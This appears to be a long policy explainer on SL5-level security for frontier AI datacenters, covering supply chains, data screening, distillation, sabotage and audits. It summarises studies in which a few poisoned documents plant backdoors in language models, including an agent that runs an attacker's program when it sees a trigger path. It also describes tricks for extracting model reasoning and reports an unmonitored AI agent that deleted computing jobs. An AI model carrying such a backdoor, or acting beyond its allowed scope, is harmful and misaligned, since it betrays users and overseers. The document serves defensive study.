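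The US military has a similar problem. A memo from the Department of Defense (2025) rules out buying hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" if it puts missions at risk. But it calls for officials to secure the department's technology against supply chain attacks only "to the maximum extent possible".

### Dependence on Chinese-made parts

Datacenter builders would struggle to follow a rule against buying from China. A report quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* says China controls the industrial base that makes most generators, transformers and other critical datacenter components. The report predicts that delivery times will lengthen "mysteriously" as China diverts parts to its own facilities. IAPS recommends identifying the key components that now come from China and moving their supply chains to more trusted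 places. Shortages are a concern even without espionage. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines how supply problems with electrical equipment could limit the US power grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030.

A company that can't replace everything should probably start with parts that contain chips and software, such as the controllers of pumps and power supplies. These could give an attacker a foothold or a way to sabotage the site, whereas a copper pipe is much harder to misuse. The company could also buy spare parts early, inspect them and lock them up, so that it is less exposed to delays and doesn't have to accept an uninspected part in an emergency.

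### From the staging area to the model

Training data can carry an attack just as hardware can. So can outside models: the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency, discusses the supply chain risks of using pretrained models and datasets from public websites. Thiergart and colleagues treat harmful content of this kind as malicious code and give it a fixed route into the site:

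1. All outside data arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated detectors look for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) and other attacks. They screen everything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and sound.
3. Data that pass can move inside. If a detector flags something or can't decide, the data go into quarantine.
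4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample large enough to check how well the detectors work, and the company clears or rejects them.
5. The company keeps examples of detected attacks for study and records which version of the detector screened which data. When a much better version comes out, it can screen the old data again.

The review in step 4 can't catch a poisoned document that the detectors don't flag, because no person would see it. People can't realistically read everything. At 300 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 5,400 years to read 260 billion tokens, which is a small dataset by the standards of frontier models. If the detectors flagged 1 percent of it, reviewing that part would still take one person 54 years.

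Screening also matters for code, because AI models increasingly help review it. The draft warns of inputs designed to fool these reviewers and of coordinated attacks on software and training data. For example, an attacker could hide a backdoor in a software package and poison the training data so that the AI reviewer overlooks the backdoor.

### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Attackers often poison training data to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger they have chosen. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

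Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mostly gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The attack didn't work with 100 documents.

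When the researchers fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples was again what mattered most. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a frontier model in a way useful to a spy. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's best. When the researchers continued training on clean data, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. They didn't test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

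Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". For 92.7 percent of the test requests with such a path, the largest agent tried to download and run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never did this, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

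The most effective poison was ordinary prose that described the trigger and the command as if documenting a routine procedure, so a detector can't just search for strange text. The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The attack still sometimes worked with about 500,000 poisoned tokens. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether 500,000 would be enough for a much larger dataset.

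This attack would fail in an SL5 Network because the agent couldn't download anything from outside. But a backdoor that made a model write subtly flawed code wouldn't need an outside connection.

### Why require screening that doesn't work yet?

Thiergart and colleagues call detecting such attacks an open research problem and say the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They still require screening and investment in better detectors, but they aren't sure the necessary breakthroughs will come.

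The requirement makes sense partly because even an imperfect filter makes the attack harder. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data and the detector catches 90 percent. The attacker then has to plant about 2,500, and the 2,250 that get caught may reveal the attack. The filter helps this much only if the attacker can't predict what will pass. Someone who has a copy of the detector can keep rewriting a document until it gets through, so the company should keep its detectors secret.

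*Follow the Gradient* (2026) presents a method for finding training examples that would push a model's weights in the same direction as known unsafe behavior. In its best result, the method ranked a random piece of insecure code above a similar piece of secure code 86.5 percent of the time. However, the researchers already knew which harmful behavior to look for, and a company screening for an unknown backdoor would not have that information.

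A company could also train a small model on a suspicious dataset and see whether it behaves oddly, but *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned data can look harmless in such a test. In one experiment, the poison was meant to make a model answer in German, but a model trained only on the poisoned examples never did. Adding clean examples of the same kind made the backdoor stronger, possibly because the contrast teaches the model that the trigger matters. The company would therefore have to test the data in the mixture it plans to use.

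The staging area is worth building early because the company can replace its detectors whenever better ones appear. But screening old data again may reveal poison that a model has already learned from. Deleting the documents won't change the model, so the company may have to retrain it or return to an earlier version.

RAND's SIDC design avoids many of these imports because it needs no training data and its software stays fixed. But importing the model could still bring in a backdoor from its training.

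## What can attackers gain without taking the weights?

A company can lose much of its lead even if its weights never leave its enclaves. A spy can learn how its researchers build models, a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of the company's model, and a saboteur can disable the datacenter.

### Why research secrets are harder to guard

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how developers use to build better models. They include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned 16 months' worth of unpublished methods could do the same work with a quarter of the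 computing power.

A July 2026 study for RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, grouped into the same nine categories RAND used for ways to steal weights. Six were not on the list for weights: watching or listening from outside the building, planting recording devices inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in casual conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks them.

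Most of the new methods would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but an insight can be tiny. Suppose a training recipe takes up 500 tokens, or about 2 kilobytes, which a researcher could memorize. A link limited to 17 kilobits per second would need three years to carry two terabytes of weights, even after tenfold compression, but only about a second to carry the recipe. The phone that picked up 60 bytes per second from an isolated computer would need about half a minute.

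Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, is simple enough that an attacker could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

Insights are also spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories, because researchers need them for their daily work. A researcher at a conference dinner may reveal a detail without realizing it is secret. An internal AI coding assistant can also leak insights if it has access to all of the company's code and suggests one team's methods to someone on another team.

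### Five levels of compartments

A company that can't lock its insights in one place can still make sure that few people know all of them. This practice, called compartmentalization, is the main principle behind the five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five attackers as SL1 to SL5. The table adapts an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in which a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how another team's secret recipe depends on that data.

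| Level | How the researcher gets an answer | What a spy gains by taking over the researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Every team's insights |
| ISL2 | Asks a manager, who gets a summary from the other team | The researcher's own team's insights and the summary |
| ISL3 | Receives a sanitized summary through a monitored channel between code-named compartments | The same, but unusual requests raise an alarm |
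| ISL4 | Receives a uniquely marked summary after two people on the other team approve it | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced, and other teams' data are encrypted with different keys |
| ISL5 | Asks through an administrative office; the summary arrives on physical media under a two-person rule | Only what is in the researcher's own compartment, with no network route to any other |

Compartments limit the damage from a leak, though they don't make one less likely. Suppose a company has five research teams, each with an independent 20 percent chance of employing a spy. The chance of at least one spy is 67 percent. If everyone can read everything, that is also the chance of losing all the insights. With perfect compartments, the company loses them all only if every team has a spy, which has about a 0.03 percent chance of happening.

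ISL5 would change how a research organization works and how its staff live. Access would require a clearance from a single country's government, or equivalent vetting. Staff couldn't work on protected insights from home or discuss them outside approved areas, even in person. The company would restrict their travel and might require them to live on or next to the site. Nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and moving between them might require a cooling-off period. The compartments would also have separate suppliers.

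These rules are especially hard on AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and would have significant drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefit outweighed them. ISL5 could even backfire if the restrictions made researchers quit and take their knowledge with them.

Guarding weights is less valuable if attackers can steal insights instead, but how much less depends on the attacker. Stolen weights are useful right away, whereas a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers. Guarding the weights therefore keeps most of its value against a terrorist group, but less against a state with its own advanced AI companies, which could use stolen insights in every later model. If it stole those insights, guarding the weights would mainly delay the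 state by the time it needs to train a comparable model. A company that wants to protect its insights still has to guard its weights, because they can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

### Learning from a model's answers

To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Their competitors can do it too, without access to the weights.

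Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

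The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Much of this effort went into obtaining the reasoning that Claude writes before its final answer, which is especially useful for training. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful tricks on a larger scale. Another had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

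The US government made similar accusations that month, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

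Some details of the US account are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original versions of both, so the agencies may mean later versions. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic doesn't mention in its own account of Moonshot's campaign. There is strong evidence that companies collected answers on a huge scale, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved.

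### What distillation does and doesn't transfer

A distilled model learns to imitate the original's behavior, including ways of reasoning that help with tasks the prompts never covered. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original's safeguards against misuse don't transfer to the distilled model.

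An attacker who trains a model to imitate another from its answers doesn't get the original's weights. They need a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, and they can learn only what the answers reveal. They also need continued access to the original, which its owner can try to cut off. Someone who stole the weights could run the original themselves and generate as many answers as they liked, and the owner couldn't stop them by banning an account.

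### Public models and internal ones

SL5 does little to stop attackers from distilling a model that anyone can buy access to. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that sells access to American models in China at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. Some sellers hire people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Sellers also make money by selling records of their customers' conversations, so an AI company can buy training data without prompting the model itself. Uren expects this market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban.

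Defenders can still make distillation harder. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run around the clock without normal human variation. Companies can also limit the depth of reasoning they show suspicious users, or quietly switch them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, gave up copying Fable's hacking abilities after safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's top model, so one company's defenses may only divert an attacker to other models.

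A company has much more control over a model it uses only internally. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which weren't available to the general public. In an SL5 Network, every user is a vetted employee or an AI agent under the company's control, and no answers leave it over a network connection.

The bandwidth limit itself is a weak defense against distillation, because a useful set of answers is much smaller than the weights. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would amount to 64 gigabytes of text. An attacker could send them out of an enclave over the 17-kilobit link in less than a year, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take about three days. Compression would shorten both times.

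An insider would still have to carry the text across the outer air gap, so the company should check what people take out and log who asks what. A researcher who asks 150,000 questions would stand out, but the same number would be easier to hide among the work of 100,000 AI agents. The agents' reports might also make good training data, even if nobody had planned to distill the model.

RAND's design for a site that only answers questions is more exposed, because it exists to send answers to users. The diodes and format checks would let through a hostile user's questions and the answers to them, just as they would for anyone else. The owner therefore has to choose users carefully and limit how much each can ask.

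Distillation most reduces the value of guarding a model's weights after the model goes on public sale. Even then, securing the weights keeps competitors from getting an exact copy and makes them pay for training. But SL5 is most valuable before a model's release, or for a model the company never releases.

### Shutting down a datacenter for $20,000

Attackers can sabotage a datacenter without learning anything from its models. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, claimed in 2025 that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion datacenter for six months to a year. TIME saw only a redacted version of the report, without the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check the cost, the length of the outage or how likely the attack is to succeed.

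The general idea is plausible, because a datacenter can't run without some parts that are hard to replace. Every large site needs electrical transformers, for example, which convert power from the grid to the voltages its equipment uses. Many of the Chinese-made components that datacenters depend on have waiting lists of several years, according to Gladstone's report. Gladstone also said it had learned of an attempted attack on one component, which it didn't name, that would have shut down a similar datacenter for months.

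If the $20,000 figure is even roughly right, sabotage doesn't require a leading state. The amount is above RAND's $10,000 limit for an OC2 operation but far below the $1 million limit for OC3, the category that includes crime syndicates. A company well protected against a billion-dollar theft could therefore still be vulnerable to a much poorer attacker who only wants to stop its work.

A state can also attack openly. In March 2026, Iranian strikes hit Amazon datacenters in the Gulf. Most SL5 measures would do little against such an attack. Encryption, data diodes and bandwidth limits control where information goes, so they can't stop a drone carrying explosives. A fence may stop a truck but not an aircraft, and the metal layer that blocks radio signals isn't designed as armor. Guards who arrive within five minutes can't undo damage to equipment such as transformers.

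Some SL5 measures help against quieter sabotage. An air gap makes it harder to disrupt the machines remotely, and supplier checks may reveal an altered pump controller or poisoned training data. Protecting against physical destruction requires other measures, such as stronger buildings, spare transformers stored away from the ones in use, and a second site. Air defense is a job for governments, so a company may have to consider which country can protect a site when choosing where to build.

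### When secrecy makes recovery harder

Several measures that protect secrets also make a site easier to disrupt or slower to repair:

- Escorts and inspections delay emergency repairs. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow no exceptions to the security rules even when systems are down.
- Tamper protection may erase keys when it detects interference, so a saboteur might set it off on purpose.
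- If the limits on data transfers lead a company to do all its training at one very large site, an attacker has a single target.

A second site would help the company recover, but it also gives thieves another target. Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance per year of a long outage and a 5 percent chance of losing the weights to a thief. With two independent sites, the chance that both suffer an outage in the same year falls to 1 percent, but the chance of theft from at least one rises to almost 10 percent. The sites may not be independent, since a war or a shortage of electrical transformers could affect both.

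The company can avoid part of this trade-off by planning for the model to survive even if the service goes down. Two terabytes of encrypted weights fit on a small drive, which the company can lock in a distant vault and protect with a split key. If a strike destroys the datacenter, the company still has its model but can't run it until it finds enough secure computing power, which could take months.

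Distillation and the theft of insights reduce the value of guarding weights more than sabotage does, because destroying a datacenter gives the attacker no new abilities. Sabotage may even make guarding the weights more important, since a rival that copied them before destroying the datacenter could keep using the model while its developer waited for new electrical transformers.

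## How close are AI companies to SL5, and who can tell?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be about two levels short of SL5. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that both companies scored at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, in security assessments. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters couldn't verify the report.

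Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). So the rating doesn't rest on anonymous sources alone, although Rosen may have drawn on the same assessments.

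Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema summarizes. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment, and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security. OpenAI, which according to ynet did not respond immediately, said securing its models is a high priority and that it has several layers of defenses, some of which use AI.

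The rating is hard to judge because the coverage omits who the assessors were, when they did the work and which systems they examined. "Slightly below" SL3 could mean a few missing controls or a serious weakness. The coverage also includes no rating for Google DeepMind.

### Has anything improved since 2025?

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A few very advanced ones might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. The estimate was a personal judgment based on contact with the companies.

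If both estimates are right, the leading companies have risen by at most one level in about 18 months. At that pace, they would reach SL5 around the end of 2029. That date is probably too early, because the levels aren't evenly spaced. The attacker's maximum budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4, then a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

A company can also drop to a lower level even as its defenses improve, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave three reasons to expect this kind of pressure, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). New computing power comes from providers whose security varies. AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. As companies make it harder to misuse or distill their models through normal access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

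### What the companies have built

Anthropic's description of its security is close to the leaked rating. According to the same blog post, the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic said that no frontier AI developer currently meets that higher standard.

Anthropic listed ten controls. Some resemble SL5 measures, such as limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and lists of permitted programs. Others suit a system that people reach over a network, such as requiring staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. SL5 would instead put the weights behind an air gap. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

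It has since set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, begun replacing some outside software with its own, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Fixing that many issues takes a lot of work, but outsiders can't tell from the count how secure the systems are now, because they don't know how serious those issues were or how many remain.

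OpenAI has been tightening its security since 2024. Babel's *FT*, a summary of a July 2025 Financial Times article, describes fingerprint checks for some rooms and offline systems for much of the company's proprietary technology. Nothing could connect to the internet without specific approval. Staff working on the o1 model had to confirm that colleagues were on the project before discussing it in shared offices. These measures are forms of isolation and compartmentalization, but more than a year later the assessors still put OpenAI at about SL3.

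### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said model weights, source code and conversations were not exposed. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

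In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, called what was apparently the same intrusion the scariest of a recent series of hacks. Mowshowitz also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both build mainly on Slack, a commercial messaging service.

The intrusion doesn't contradict a rating of SL3 for weights, because a company can protect its weights at one level and its office systems at another. But it showed a weakness elsewhere in the company, which matters because internal messages can contain research secrets, and a spy can learn from them who looks after the weights and which of those people are unhappy.

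Another incident, in April 2026, also started outside the company. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks before Anthropic noticed, which would be a long time if the attacker were a state. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never had access to weights.

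### What do company policies commit to?

By December 2025, 12 companies had published frontier AI safety policies, and 11 of the policies had provisions on protecting weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies mostly use thresholds that require a company to protect a model better once it gains a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR quotes, requires "appropriate security controls" during development for models that reach its "High" threshold. An outsider can't tell from that phrase which attackers the controls should stop. OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety throughout a model's life on November 18, 2026, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), so these requirements may have changed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is likewise based on "critical capability levels", at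 which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to the upper end of RAND's scale. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should be required to do. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry recommendation names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the CEO. Mowshowitz argues that nothing in the policy is a real commitment, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

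None of the three companies is known to have committed to SL5. A promise to reach it by a set date would be hard to keep while the task force's standard is still a draft.

Whether a company meets its security policy can depend on whom the policy counts as an insider. Version 3.0 requires security to cover insiders, but the August risk report excludes "sophisticated" ones. In an online dispute about an earlier version, one side counted only people with authorized access to the weights. The other counted everyone who could reach the machines that process them, including staff at cloud partners, and thought this could be thousands of people. If a policy excludes that whole group, a technician could steal the weights without the company breaking its promise.

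### Prototypes and the buildings already going up

There are no public results from a working SL5 site. The closest thing is the mock datacenters that Thiergart's team is prototyping with AI companies, but MATS doesn't say how big they are or whether anyone has attacked them.

Tests at even a small mock site could settle some of the draft standard's open questions, such as how strong the rack shielding needs to be, and measure how much the rules slow researchers down. They would provide weaker evidence about real attacks, because a state has no reason to use a valuable zero-day on a site with no real weights. A year without incident at a prototype would therefore prove very little.

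Meanwhile, companies are building ordinary datacenters on a huge scale. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told TIME in 2025 that even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage. He warned that dozens of sites might end up as "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them. This may be too pessimistic for a company that needs SL5 only for its internal models, since it could build one new site for those and keep serving customers from the others.

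### The gap in official standards

No official body certifies that a company meets SL5. In July 2026, NIST published an initial draft of Special Publication 800-239, on AI datacenter security, and collected comments on it until September. In the draft, NIST says the field lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices for securing AI datacenters.

The document is a first step toward filling this gap. It compares AI datacenters with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and lists the threats that are new or worse. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the suppliers and the staff to a separate effort. The areas it leaves out are the ones where RAND's experts disagreed most about what a state can do.

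Existing certificates don't help much either. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed widely used standards in February 2026, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which many companies already use to reassure customers. It found them effective in the settings for which people wrote them, but saw several gaps for AI training:

- Many standards assume that defenders can inspect traffic as it passes certain points. The fast networks between accelerators have no such points.
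- A checkpoint, a saved state from which a training run can resume after a crash, is also a portable copy of the model. The standards say too little about protecting it.
- The industry has no common terms for incidents such as weight theft or a sabotaged training run, so companies can't easily compare or report them.

A datacenter could therefore hold a valid certificate even if nobody has checked the part of the network where weights move fastest. The foundation concludes that AI companies have to either treat their sites like ordinary datacenters or improvise controls "without a consistent, proven basis for assurance". It recommends extending existing standards with overlays, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their SL5 draft a month later.

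### What would count as evidence?

RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim that a system stops most top-priority operations, so a company has to argue that its system qualifies, and others have to judge that argument. The company could use six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control checklist | The company has put the listed measures in place | Badly implemented measures, and attacks the list doesn't cover |
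| Red-teaming (hired attackers) | Particular weaknesses, and how fast the defenders react | Methods that only states have |
| Exfiltration test | How much data can leave by the routes tested | Routes that nobody thought to test |
| Self-certification | The people who know the system best believe it is secure | Their mistakes and their interest in a good result |
| Government accreditation | Inspectors with secret knowledge of attackers found the site acceptable | Changes since the inspection, and spies inside the government |
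| Formal verification | A component's design meets its specification for every possible input | Errors in the specification, the manufacturing or the rest of the site |

Outsiders can learn little from a checklist of controls. Anyone can tick off all ten of Anthropic's controls, for example, but six of them have exceptions that the public can't see.

Self-certification can fail even when a company is honest. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors ran without the filters meant to block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so the problem couldn't show up in the logs. In another case, an AI agent that Anthropic wasn't monitoring deleted many computing jobs, and the company learned about the agent only because the jobs were gone. A company wouldn't notice weight theft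 this way, because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

### The price of a realistic attack

Hired attackers would provide the most direct evidence if they could imitate an OC5 operation. If "most" means more than half, a company would need at least five failed attacks, and no successful ones, to support the claim that its system stops most such attacks at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A system that stops only half of all attacks would still survive four in a row about 6 percent of the time and five in a row about 3 percent.

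Five attacks at RAND's maximum budget would cost $5 million for SL3, which a large AI company can easily afford, but $5 billion for SL5. Each SL5 attack could take years and 1,000 experts, and the site would have changed by the time the last one failed.

A cheaper method is to give the testers whatever a state would have to buy or steal. The company could hand them an administrator's password and control of every host computer in an enclave, then see whether they can get past the next layer. This fits RAND's requirement that each layer hold even if the others have failed. The testers wouldn't need their own zero-days, so a small team could run the test in weeks.

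In one such test, a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. But testing each layer separately can miss a single weakness that defeats several layers, such as a shared supplier, unless someone looks for it specifically.

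### Trying to steal a fake model

An exfiltration test checks the outcome the owner cares about, which is whether attackers can get data out. Suppose a company puts a two-terabyte file of random numbers in a Weight Enclave, gives testers full control of the machines there, and lets them try to get the file out for 30 days. If the outgoing link is limited to 1 megabit per second, it can carry at most 324 gigabytes in that time, about 16 percent of the file. If the testers end up with more than that, some of the data must have left by another route.

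The result is useful even if the testers stay below the limit, because the company learns how long its staff took to notice. The testers' job is harder than a thief's in one respect, because they can't compress random numbers, while a thief could compress real weights at least tenfold. The company should therefore compare the amount of data the testers got out with the size of a compressed model.

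The test can't measure a bribe that nobody offered or a radio signal that nobody tried to pick up.

### What a proof adds

Unlike these tests, a formal proof covers inputs that nobody thought to try. It is also easy to share, because other people can check it with a computer instead of trusting the company that wrote it.

A small chip can limit how much data leaves an enclave. Engineers might prove that it never passes more than one bit per thousand ticks of its clock, whatever the machines behind it send. At a billion ticks per second, that is a limit of 1 megabit per second. But if an attacker doubles the clock speed, up to 2 megabits per second could get out, and the proof would still be correct. Someone also has to confirm that the installed chip matches the design and that no other cable leaves the enclave.

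Proofs are therefore most convincing for small parts that do one simple job, such as limiters, format checkers and the rules for passing messages between partitions. If a design depends on only a few such parts, inspectors can focus on whether those parts are genuine and whether anything bypasses them. A proof about a whole research network, with thousands of changing programs, is much further off.

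### Inspections go out of date

Traditional audits examine a system at one moment, as NIST points out, but AI datacenters change constantly. At the largest sites, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each repair may bring in a new part, so after a few months the audit report no longer fully matches the site. NIST recommends building checks and continuous monitoring into a datacenter from the start.

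Automatic checks can also miss a compromise. Many servers contain a small management computer that works independently of the main operating system and can change how the server starts up. Malicious firmware can remain even after someone reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk. An inspector who runs a test program on a compromised server might therefore get a clean result. The checks need to start from hardware that the attacker can't rewrite, such as a root of trust.

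### Who should do the checking?

Few people are qualified to judge whether an AI company meets SL5, because inspectors must have secret knowledge of what states can do, access to the company's most sensitive systems, and no stake in the result.

Government agencies have the knowledge to help judge whether a company has reached SL5. Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialized government expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Free Press Journal. Thiergart suggested in 2025 that the intelligence community help by testing companies' defenses. But the CIA and the NSA have lost some of their own most closely held tools, so government approval would be good evidence of security, not a guarantee. The draft SL5 standard doesn't require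 government approval and has the company's own security officer approve a finished Red Zone.

Another option is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes making them part of US law. Amodei mainly wants them to assess the risks of AI models, but because they are there every day, they could also see whether staff follow the security rules when a deadline is close, which a visiting auditor probably wouldn't. At SL5, though, each evaluator would be one more person to vet, and their notes on unfixed weaknesses would be worth stealing.

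The public will see only part of what evaluators find. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring system out of the public version of its risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on the evaluators' judgment. A company could still publish which models and threats its security claim covers, who tested the site and when, how many exceptions remain open, and when the claim expires without a retest.

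## What would SL5 cost, and is it worth it?

Nobody appears to have published a full estimate of what SL5 would cost. The best-known figure comes from Nevo, who writes that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Nevo doesn't say how many sites that would pay for, or how much would go to chips that a company would have bought anyway, so the extra cost of the security could be a small part of the total.

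### What the money and time would go to

| Cost | Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and chips | Tens of billions of dollars, from Nevo, without a breakdown | The difference in price between an SL5 site and an ordinary one |
| Slower computing | From under 0.1 percent to 7.5 percent in tests of confidential computing | Tests on a full SL5 design |
| Slower research | None | A trial in which researchers work under the rules |
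| Smaller staff access | None | The number of people who would quit or couldn't be hired |
| Lost flexibility | None | The value of experiments that researchers would no longer try |
| Delay | At least six weeks for one Anthropic model | The delay for a move to SL5, since Anthropic's was for smaller improvements |

Slower research could easily cost more than adding SL5 to the site. Suppose SL5 adds $10 billion to the price of a site that lasts five years, or $2 billion a year. If the company spends $30 billion a year on research and the security rules make that research 10 percent less productive, it loses another $3 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but some slowdown seems certain. Rosen, the former National Security Council official who rated both leading companies below SL3, says tighter security would slow them down and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's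 *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

The largest companies could probably afford the construction, though time and research speed are scarcer for them than money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. An extra $10 billion would be a little over 1 percent of those commitments.

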